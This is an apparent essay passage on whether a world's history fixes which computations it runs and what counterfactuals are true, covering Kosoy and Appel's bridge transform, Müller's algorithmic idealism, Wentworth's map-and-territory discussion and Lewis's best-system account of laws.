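| Half-linked | a | a or b, 1/2 each | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Since r in fact outputs 0, all three hypotheses predict a. Someone who knows the output therefore cannot use the physical state to tell the hypotheses apart, for the same reason that no observation history can separate A from C. Yet the hypotheses differ on whether the world runs r.

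These answers also require the hypotheses to allow r to output either 0 or 1. Suppose the reasoner learns that r outputs 0 and removes every possibility in which it outputs 1. Each of the three hypotheses then contains only the possibility that r outputs 0 and the state is a, so the hypotheses are identical. Replacing the output 0 with 1 gives a combination that the shared hypothesis excludes, so the bridge transform implies that the world runs r. In general, if a hypothesis includes a fact about computations, the transform treats the physical world as revealing that fact. For example, a reasoner certain that 2 + 2 = 4 would always conclude that its world computes 2 + 2.

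Ordinary probabilities would cause a milder version of the same problem. If the fixed hypothesis gave each output of r a probability of 1/2, the upper probability that the world does not run r would fall from 1 to 1/2, although the state does not depend on r. With ten independent programs of this kind, the upper probability that the physical world contains no information about their outputs would be 1/1,024. In Kosoy and Appel's theory, an agent chooses a policy in advance for everything it might observe, and so avoids building what it learns into its hypotheses.

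### The same test on A, B and C

The bridge transform gives the same answer for A, B and C because it does not involve the interventions that distinguish them. Suppose again that all three programs call the same routine, flip(v), and that flip(0) and flip(1) are the only computations under consideration. In each program, x and y start at 0 and remain equal at every print, whatever flip outputs. The programs therefore relate flip's outputs to the physical record in the same way, so they are identical as hypotheses in this theory.

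The answer may change if B again uses subtraction for x and a table lookup for y, while A uses only subtraction. If the table had returned 0 for 0, y would have stayed at 0 in B but not in A, so B runs the table lookup, while A need not. This difference depends on treating the two routines' outputs as separate unknowns. If a hypothesis asserts that the routines always agree, anything that reveals one output also reveals the other, and the theory counts A as running both routines.

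### Running the program to find out

A reasoner that does not know r's output can run r and compare the result with the physical state. Ordinary probabilities, which Kosoy and Appel do not use here, give a rough idea of what the reasoner could learn from this test.

Suppose the reasoner considers the fixed and linked hypotheses equally probable and, under each, assigns probability 1/2 to each of r's two outputs. It then observes state a, which had probability 1 under the fixed hypothesis and 1/2 under the linked one, so the probability of the fixed hypothesis rises to 2/3. Next, the reasoner runs r. Under the linked hypothesis the output must now be 0, and an output of 1 would refute it. Under the fixed hypothesis each output still has probability 1/2. The output is 0, so the probability of each hypothesis returns to 1/2.

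The linked hypothesis takes a risk when the reasoner runs r, but success only restores what it lost when the reasoner saw a. If the reasoner runs r first, neither step changes the odds. This is because, for any hypothesis H,

P(states and outputs | H) = P(outputs) × P(states | outputs, H),

provided that the reasoner's beliefs about the outputs do not depend on H. The factor P(outputs) is then the same for every hypothesis and cancels out of the odds. Once the reasoner knows all the outputs, its odds are the same as if it had known them from the beginning.

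Running many programs can still provide evidence for a link if the physical states vary. Suppose 100 programs have outputs that look like coin flips, and each program has its own cell, which is in state a or b. The reasoner compares the linked hypothesis with one on which the cells are random. It first reads all the cells, which leaves the odds unchanged because it cannot guess the outputs and so expects random-looking cells under both hypotheses. It then runs the programs. Each match between an output and its cell doubles the odds in favor of the link, so 100 matches multiply them by 2^100.

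Here the reasoner learns about the physical world only by working out the results of computations. But someone who already knew the outputs would not have considered these two hypotheses observationally equivalent, since only one of them predicts the cells. A hypothesis that predicts the cells without linking them to the programs must store a list of 100 states, which makes it about 100 bits longer, as with the matching lists. A hypothesis in which the cells follow other programs that always give the same outputs might be only a few bits longer, and no comparison of outputs would count against it.

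In the interview with Filan, Kosoy describes in general terms how an agent could learn about such links. The agent starts with a prior that allows many possible links between computations and physics, or none, and uses evidence to narrow them down. It can also experiment on a computer. If running a program has no downside for the agent, Kosoy expects it to do as well as one that knew the program's output from the start, though she and Appel had not proved this.

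An embedded reasoner that runs r also changes what it is trying to find out. Its computer is part of the world and the result on the screen depends on r, so if the computer works, the world runs r, whether or not the original physical state depends on r. One cannot ask within the theory whether the world also runs r somewhere else, because the theory does not count copies. Kosoy argues that the number of copies is not well defined. Two servers in different rooms may seem to run two copies of a program, but it is less clear how many copies run on two servers side by side, or on a single computer that calculates every byte twice to guard against errors.

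### Can a world leave a computation out?

The table gives upper probabilities that the world does not run r. Under the original bridge transform, the upper probability that it does run r is 1 for all three hypotheses, including the fixed one. Suppose r outputs 0, the state is a, and α contains only the output 0. Any replacement either leaves the output at 0, which the hypothesis allows, or changes it to 1, in which case we discard the triple. The second condition therefore never rules out that the world runs r.

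Kosoy and Appel's reason for this is that any description of a world might be coarse, and a finer one might contain further computations. A description in terms of quantum fields, for example, might leave out smaller structures that run programs of their own. But this approach also restricts what an agent can want. An agent that considers the worst case has no use for a preference that the world not run some program, because the worst case is always that the world does run it. Its loss can therefore never increase when the world runs more computations. For an agent that cares only about its own experiences, death is then the worst possible outcome, and an additional copy of itself can never make things worse. Kosoy and Appel acknowledge that human preferences seem to violate this principle and consider the possibility that something is wrong with the theory.

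A revised version of the theory, published in April 2025, introduces a "conservative" bridge transform and calls the original "liberal". The conservative transform starts from the results of the liberal one in which the physical world gives as little information as possible about computations, then adds only what is needed to make them a consistent hypothesis.

| Hypothesis | Upper probability that the world runs r, liberal transform | Upper probability that the world runs r, conservative transform |
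|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 1 | 0 |
| Linked | 1 | 1 |
| Half-linked | 1 | 1/2 |

Under the conservative transform, a hypothesis can therefore imply that a world does not run r, and an agent that uses this transform can prefer such a world. The drawback is that making a hypothesis more specific can add possibilities, while the liberal transform has the useful property that it can only remove them. For example, while r's output is unknown, the fixed hypothesis implies under the conservative transform that the world does not run r. If we add the fact that r outputs 0, it implies that the world does run r.

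The two transforms start from the same hypothesis and predict the same observations, so no experiment inside the world can show which one is right. The choice between them depends on how the resulting theory behaves, such as whether it allows ordinary preferences.

### Agreement and the missing prior

Kosoy and Appel ask whether there is an objective fact about which computations a world runs. At first there seems not to be, because a hypothesis expresses an agent's beliefs, and the transform treats any fact in the hypothesis as one that the physical world reveals. An agent that knows r's output could then say that the world runs r, while an agent that does not know it could leave the question open.

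Kosoy and Appel then point out that the agents are also part of the world. If one agent has learned r's output, that agent's physical state contains the information. A second agent that knows the first is a rational physicalist should agree that the world reveals whatever the first has learned. They conclude only that these facts may be objective in some sense, and leave a formal treatment to future work.

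Kosoy told Filan that she hopes to prove an agreement theorem for physicalist agents. It would be modeled on Robert Aumann's theorem that rational agents with the same prior cannot keep disagreeing once they know each other's opinions. Agents like AIXI describe the world from their own points of view, so in a sense they do not share a prior even if they use the same formula. Physicalist agents could share one because their hypotheses do not refer to any particular observer.

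Even such a theorem would not determine which prior the agents should share. If one agent's prior favors the fixed hypothesis and another's favors the linked one, observing a and learning that r outputs 0 will not resolve their disagreement. Kosoy says the prior should favor simple hypotheses, but she and Appel did not define such a prior, and they list a Solomonoff-like prior for physicalist hypotheses as future work. She does not expect defining it to be difficult. One could replace the Turing machines in Solomonoff's construction with machines that consult an oracle, and treat the oracle's answers as the source of Knightian uncertainty.

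Like the Solomonoff prior, a prior of this kind would depend on the choice of language. In most languages, the fixed hypothesis would probably be shorter than the linked one because it can omit r. A language whose basic commands set the physical state from r's output could make the linked hypothesis shorter, and a reasoner using that language would then favor a world that runs r.

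## Is there a fact about the counterfactuals?

A reasoner in the world of A, B or C can rank A above C only because of its prior, and no observation will change the ranking. Whether the ranking can be mistaken depends on what, if anything, makes it true that y would have been 1 if x had been 1. Realists hold that the answer is a fact about the world, whether or not anyone can find it. Others hold that only predictions matter, others that counterfactuals belong to the reasoner's model of the world, and others that counterfactuals follow from the best summary of what actually happens.

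### Laws and powers behind the record

Realists think there is more to a world than its history. In a world that runs A, something makes y follow x, and in a world that runs C, something makes x follow y. Some realists think it is a law of nature. Others think it is a power, like the fragility of a glass that nobody ever drops. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Maudlin, who devised Olympia, as someone who analyzes counterfactuals in terms of laws.

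Realists can take a good example from physics. Empty, flat spacetime satisfies the equations of general relativity, and it is also the spacetime of special relativity. If it had contained a star, it would have curved under general relativity and stayed flat under special relativity. It seems possible for an empty world to have either set of laws. Two empty worlds with different laws would be history-equivalent but differ in what would have happened if they had contained a star.

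In *Some thoughts on "The Nature of Counterfactuals"*, the pseudonymous writer tailcalled uses entropy, a measure of disorder, to argue that causation is real. The known laws of physics work almost as well backward as forward, yet the universe began in a highly ordered state and has become more disordered since. If the final state had come first and caused the rest, it would have to be one of the extremely rare states that lead back to an ordered beginning. If a common cause had fixed both past and future, it would have to already contain the whole course of events, because tiny differences soon grow large in a chaotic system. A history picked at random from those that obey the laws would almost never show a steady rise in disorder. An ordered start followed by lawful change explains that rise much better than these alternatives.

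Like the case against coincidence in the matching lists, this argument relies on a preference for explanations that need little information. It does not exclude a program that runs physics forward from the ordered start, stores the final state, and then generates the history backward from there, because this would add only a fixed number of bits. It also does not distinguish A from C, since both begin in the same simple state and run forward.

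The main objection to realism is that a reasoner with the wrong prior would never discover the error. Realists can reply that truth does not depend on evidence. There is a fact about how many fish were in the sea exactly a million years ago, even if no trace of the number remains. But the realist also has to accept a fact about whether A or C was running that even a complete record of x and y would not determine, whereas a complete record of the past would include the number of fish.

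Realism also does little to make a prior right or wrong. If C is the true program, a reasoner that gives A a probability of 8/9 has put most of its confidence in the wrong program. It may still have reasoned well, like someone who bet against rolling a six and lost. For 8/9 to be the wrong probability, it would need something to match, such as how often worlds of each kind occur. The history of a single world contains no information about those frequencies.

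### Keeping only the predictions

Anyone who distrusts counterfactual facts can drop them and keep only the predictions. Markus Müller, the physicist who tried to average over all computers, has developed such a theory, called algorithmic idealism. He debates it with the philosopher Kelvin McQueen, a realist, in *Realism about the external world* (McQueen and Müller, 2026). They call this an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to locate their disagreement.

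Müller's theory begins with self states, which are patterns that contain everything about a person at one moment, including memories and unconscious information. In the simplest version, a self state is a string of bits that grows one bit at a time. If your state is x, the chance that the next bit is b, written P_U(b | x), is the probability that a Solomonoff reasoner using the universal machine U would give to b. Müller treats this number as an objective chance, not as anyone's degree of belief. In this theory, no external world produces the states. Müller uses Turing machines only to define the chances and does not claim that the universe is a computation.

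Different universal machines U give different probabilities P_U, so the theory claims only what holds on every universal machine, provided the machine stays fixed as the data come in. Müller (2017), in *Law without law*, accepts that nature then does not determine the exact probabilities. In an imagined dialogue, one physicist complains that a good theory should state them, and another, the Gambler, replies that nature lacks the structure to determine them. The theory does imply that if a computable regularity has held for long enough, every P_U gives a high probability to its continuing.

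Let μ be a computable probability distribution and K(μ) the length of the shortest program that generates it. One can then prove that, with probability at least 2^(−K(μ)), the chances P_U converge to those given by μ. A person to whom this happens will have experiences that seem to come from a world with simple, probabilistic laws.

In *Algorithmic idealism*, Müller (2024) argues for the theory on the grounds that it answers questions physics does not. One example is a dying patient who has paid to have their brain scanned and simulated on a computer, and who asks whether they will really wake up in the simulation. The doctor calls this a non-question because the patient already knows everything that will be the case in the world: there is a human being now and there will be a running program later. Müller thinks the question has an answer, even though only the patient could ever check it.

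McQueen asks what the chances apply to. A chance of moving from one state to another seems to require someone who moves. If selves exist in addition to their states, a relative's self could move into an improbable state while you kept talking to whatever it left behind. If selves are only collections of connected states, something has to connect them, and theories of this kind usually rely on continuity in space and time, which patterns without a world do not have.

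Müller replies that the theory does not need selves. It treats "What will happen to me next?" as a basic question, much as physicists use quantum probabilities without agreeing on what they mean. Suppose a machine duplicates Alice, then duplicates both copies, and so on. After n rounds, 2^n people remember being Alice, and all of them are conscious. The theory gives Alice a chance of becoming each one, although no outsider could determine which one she became. Müller concedes that the meaning of these chances needs more work, because nobody can test them by repeating an experiment many times and letting others inspect the results.

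McQueen's other objection concerns Boltzmann brains, which are brains with false memories, briefly assembled from matter by random motion. Some cosmological models contain so many that you would seem to be one. In Müller's theory their number is irrelevant, because ordinary life is a more compressible continuation of your present state than sudden disintegration. McQueen points out that a self state includes unconscious information, so a Boltzmann brain's state might already contain signs of its surroundings, which would make the disintegration predictable. Müller answers that a random fluctuation leaves a brain almost uncorrelated with its surroundings. But he accepts that people do not know their entire self state, and that the theory has to explain how they should make predictions without knowing it.

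The difference between A and C fails the test of holding on every universal machine. P_U gives only the probability of each output, so "the world runs A" is not a claim about P_U. Adding a rule that assigns mechanisms to codes does not help, because swapping two codes changes the odds of A against C from 8:1 to 1:8. The theorem about apparent worlds does not help either, because A, B and C all generate the same distribution μ.

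If x and y keep matching, every universal machine still eventually assigns a high probability to the next match. Likewise, if a lamp has lit at every pull of a lever, every machine eventually assigns a high probability to its lighting at the next pull. The theory does not determine whether the lamp would have lit at an earlier trial without the pull, because that is not a prediction.

### Models that the world constrains

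Making decisions seems to require more than predictions. In 2019 the researcher John Wentworth published *Is Causality in the Map or the Territory?*, where the map is a reasoner's model and the territory is the world. A commenter, Shmi, urged people to give up counterfactuals and ask only what a system will do in a similar setup if they act in a certain way. Wentworth answered with the example of a kidnapping, in which parents may pay a ransom because of what they believe would happen if they refused. To explain their decision, we have to mention their beliefs about something that never happens.

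Wentworth's post compares two circuits, each with a 1,000-ohm resistor. The supply in the first keeps the voltage at 1 volt, and the supply in the second keeps the current at 1 milliamp. The measurements are identical, but an engineer would say that the voltage causes the current in the first circuit and the current causes the voltage in the second. If the resistor were 2,000 ohms instead, the current would halve in the first circuit and the voltage would double in the second.

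| Resistor | With the voltage supply | With the current supply |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 ohms (actual) | 1 volt, 1 milliamp | 1 volt, 1 milliamp |
| 2,000 ohms | 1 volt, 0.5 milliamps | 2 volts, 1 milliamp |

Wentworth first described the answers to counterfactual questions about a circuit as properties of the territory, because we can physically swap a resistor. The choice of which questions a model should answer belongs mainly to the map, but the territory affects it too. A short description of each component is enough to answer every question about voltage and current. A model would need much more unrelated information to also give the weight of the parts and the number of protons in a wire modulo 3.

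The commenter Daniel Kokotajlo objected to the word "can". Unless someone swaps the resistor, "we can swap it and see" is a claim about what would happen, so Wentworth had explained counterfactuals with more counterfactuals. Wentworth basically agreed and concluded that counterfactuals ultimately belong to the map. But a map has to match the territory to be useful for almost any purpose, and Wentworth thinks this limits counterfactuals about as much as it limits probabilities. Another commenter, Richard Kennaway, gave the more realist reply that our knowledge of how a steam engine's piston and flywheel connect is in the map, but the linkage itself is also in the territory.

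The limits are real for the resistor because the two supplies differ internally. Commenters pointed out that a current supply is typically a voltage supply with a controller that adjusts the voltage to keep the current steady. A complete record of every component would therefore show which supply was in use, even if nobody touched the resistor. A and C have no such hidden parts. Wentworth also imagined leaving the circuit in the woods, where passing animals might turn the knob and temperature changes might alter the resistance, so a poor model would make wrong predictions. Nothing ever interferes with x in the worlds of A and C, so both models match the territory perfectly.

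Controllers can also make a system behave as if it had a different causal structure. Turning a thermostat's dial changes the room's temperature, although the underlying causes run in a loop between the sensor and the heater. *Cartographic Processes*, an earlier post, conjectures that a model's counterfactual structure matches the world's only through leaving out detail, through processes of this kind, or through both. The conjecture assumes that the world has a causal structure, which is the point in dispute for A and C.

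Jessica Taylor, a researcher on the theory of agents, has proposed two ways to avoid logical counterfactuals. A robot might choose action X and later confirm that its source code outputs X in that situation. If it then asks what would have happened had it chosen Y, it seems to need a world in which the same code outputs Y, which is a contradiction.

Taylor's first proposal is that there is no fact about what would have happened. Before acting, the robot does not know what it will do, and it can choose by working out what follows from each action. Once it knows its choice, the other possibilities are gone. This proposal makes it hard for one agent to judge whether another chose well, because agents with different knowledge recognize different possibilities.

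The other proposal, which Taylor came to prefer, is that if the robot had chosen Y, it would have had different code and would have seen that code when it looked. This removes the contradiction. A critic replied that the most probable world with such a robot might be very unlike the real one and therefore a poor guide to action. Taylor thought it even stranger to imagine that the original code, built to make the best choice, had chosen something obviously worse. Applied to whole worlds, this approach implies that if x had been 1 at step 3, the world program would have been different. A reasoner must use its prior to rank the alternative programs in order to say what else would have changed.

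Chris Leong argues in *The Nature of Counterfactuals* that we cannot justify counterfactuals without using them. Leong asks why nobody adopts crazy ones, such as the belief that the world would explode if a certain blog post appeared. The natural answer is that people who reasoned this way would do worse, but to say this we have to imagine people who reason differently and compare how they would do in various possible worlds. An agent that makes this comparison with its own set of possible worlds will therefore tend to conclude that agents who use the same set make the best decisions.

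A reasoner who favors A and one who favors C would be in this position. Suppose they try to settle their disagreement by asking who would win a bet if something held x at 1. Each can prove that their own view would do better, because the world would then print 1111… under A and 0101… under C.

Leong accepts the circle and compares the view with Immanuel Kant's idea that the mind imposes basic concepts on experience. Unlike Kant, Leong thinks evidence can change these concepts, as relativity changed our concepts of space and time. A later post, *Getting Unstuck on Counterfactuals*, suggests reflective equilibrium, which means revising principles and judgments until they fit together. We may begin with one decision theory, use it to find a better one, and then give up the first. This is a sensible way to improve a view, but reasoners who start with different views may end up with different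 ones.

In a reply that won a prize Leong had offered, tailcalled tries to avoid circularity by appealing to evolution. Organisms with slightly different DNA actually exist, and those that reason well about causes leave more descendants. This describes what happens rather than what would have happened, although tailcalled allows that some circularity may remain. Evolution can explain why people expect glass to break when it falls, because glasses do fall, but it cannot favor organisms that believe in A over those that believe in C, because the two beliefs never lead to different results.

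### The best summary of the history

*Why are counterfactuals elusive?* traces the trouble with counterfactuals to the choice of concepts for describing the world. The philosopher David Lewis met the same problem in a theory of laws that begins with history alone. The theory arranges all the true statements about everything that ever happens into competing systems of axioms. According to PhilPapers' *Best-Systems Analyses*, a contingent generalization is a law if it is an axiom or theorem of the one system with by far the best combination of simplicity, strength (how much information the system gives about the world) and fit (how well its probabilities agree with what actually happens).

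This resembles what a Solomonoff reasoner does when it looks for a short program.

| Best-system account | Solomonoff reasoner |
|---|---|
| The complete history of the world | The observations so far |
| A system of axioms | A program that prints the observations |
| Simplicity | Short instructions |
| Strength | Few stored bits beyond the instructions |
| Fit | A high probability for the observations |
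| The language of the axioms | The universal machine |

In the matching lists, "y equals x" is a simple axiom that replaces 1,000 bits of separate facts about y, so it would belong to the best system by almost any standard. Solomonoff's reasoner weighs every program that fits, while Lewis selects a single system. The more important difference is that a realist treats a preference for simple programs as a guess about a hidden fact, whereas for Lewis, being part of the best system is what makes a generalization a law. On his view, worlds with the same history have the same laws, so A and C describe a single world, and there is no hidden fact about which a prior could be wrong forever.

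Lewis still needs a way to get counterfactuals from laws. In outline, "if x had been 1, y would have been 1" is true if y is 1 in the histories most similar to the actual one in which x is 1. Similar histories contain few violations of the laws and match the actual facts closely. For the small programs, this does not give a definite answer. We can write them as lists of axioms:

- A: x starts at 0, x always flips, and y always equals x.
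- B: x and y start at 0, and each always flips.
- C: y starts at 0, y always flips, and x always equals y.

Each list implies the other two, so all three are the same system in different words. The table gives the number of violations in each of the histories that A, B and C would produce if x were changed to 1 at step 3.

| What changes | Violations of A's axioms | Violations of B's axioms | Violations of C's axioms |
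|---|---|---|---|
| x and y, from step 3 on | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| x alone, from step 3 on | Endless | 1 | Endless |
| x alone, at step 3 only | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Under A's axioms, both variables change in the history with the fewest violations, so y would have been 1. Under B's axioms, it would have been 0. Under C's axioms, two histories tie, and y is 0 in the one that matches the actual facts more closely. If we count violations of all three regularities together (x flips, y flips, and they are equal), changing either variable at step 3 would change both, which is not true in any of the three programs.

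A's list becomes C's when x and y exchange names, so only a language that treats the two names differently can rank one list as simpler than the other. Lewis hoped that one system would be far ahead on every reasonable standard. Copying is far ahead of a thousand coincidences in this way, but neither A nor C is far ahead of the other.

In some languages, choosing the best system can give the wrong laws even in the easy cases. Lewis considered a predicate F that is true of everything in the actual world and of nothing in any other possible world. The single axiom "everything is F" is extremely simple, and it is as strong as possible because it excludes every world unlike ours. It would therefore be the best system, and every truth would count as a law.

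The same trick works with universal machines. For any history that a computer can generate, we can build a universal machine that prints the whole history when its tape begins with 0 and runs an ordinary universal machine on the rest of the tape when it begins with 1. On this machine the history has a one-bit program. F and the one-bit code are both short only because someone has put the content of the world into the language. The code also leaves open what would have happened if x had been 1, unless the builder adds mechanisms to it. A reasoner who must choose a machine before seeing the data cannot use this trick on purpose, but Lewis's account compares systems after the history is complete.

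Lewis's solution was to require every predicate to refer to a perfectly natural property, such as negative charge. This excludes F, which is an artificial collection, and a similar rule would exclude the machine with the one-bit code. But it brings back the objection to realism, because the properties that physicists find useful might not be the perfectly natural ones. A reasoner whose language had the wrong predicates could be wrong about the laws forever. In B, nothing the reasoner observes reveals whether the natural variables are x and y or x and z.

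Later philosophers have tried to do without natural properties. Jonathan Cohen and Craig Callender call one family of such theories "better best systems". On their view, laws are relative to a choice of basic vocabulary, so each science, such as biology or physics, can have its own laws. *No Work For a Theory of Universals* compares several versions of the best-system account and modifies Lewis's other theories so that they do not need natural properties either. Kimpton-Nye, in *Humean Laws in an unHumean World*, combines the best-system account of laws with irreducible powers, which Lewis rejected. A and C could then differ in their powers again, and the realist's difficulty would return.

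Lewis's order of explanation may also be backward. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the philosopher Marc Lange analyzes laws in terms of counterfactual stability, which roughly means that laws are the truths that would still have held under a wide range of suppositions. If Lange is right, we need to know what would have happened before we can say what the laws are, and we can't learn that from a summary of the actual history.

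If laws are relative to a language, a reasoner whose language favors A and one whose language favors C can both be right. In Neth's dilemma, differences in language may also affect predictions, but A and C make the same predictions. The hope that physicalist agents could agree about which computations a world runs also depends on their sharing a prior. Two reasoners with different languages could agree about everything that happens, and about which answer each language gives to "what if x had been 1?", and still not agree on a single answer.
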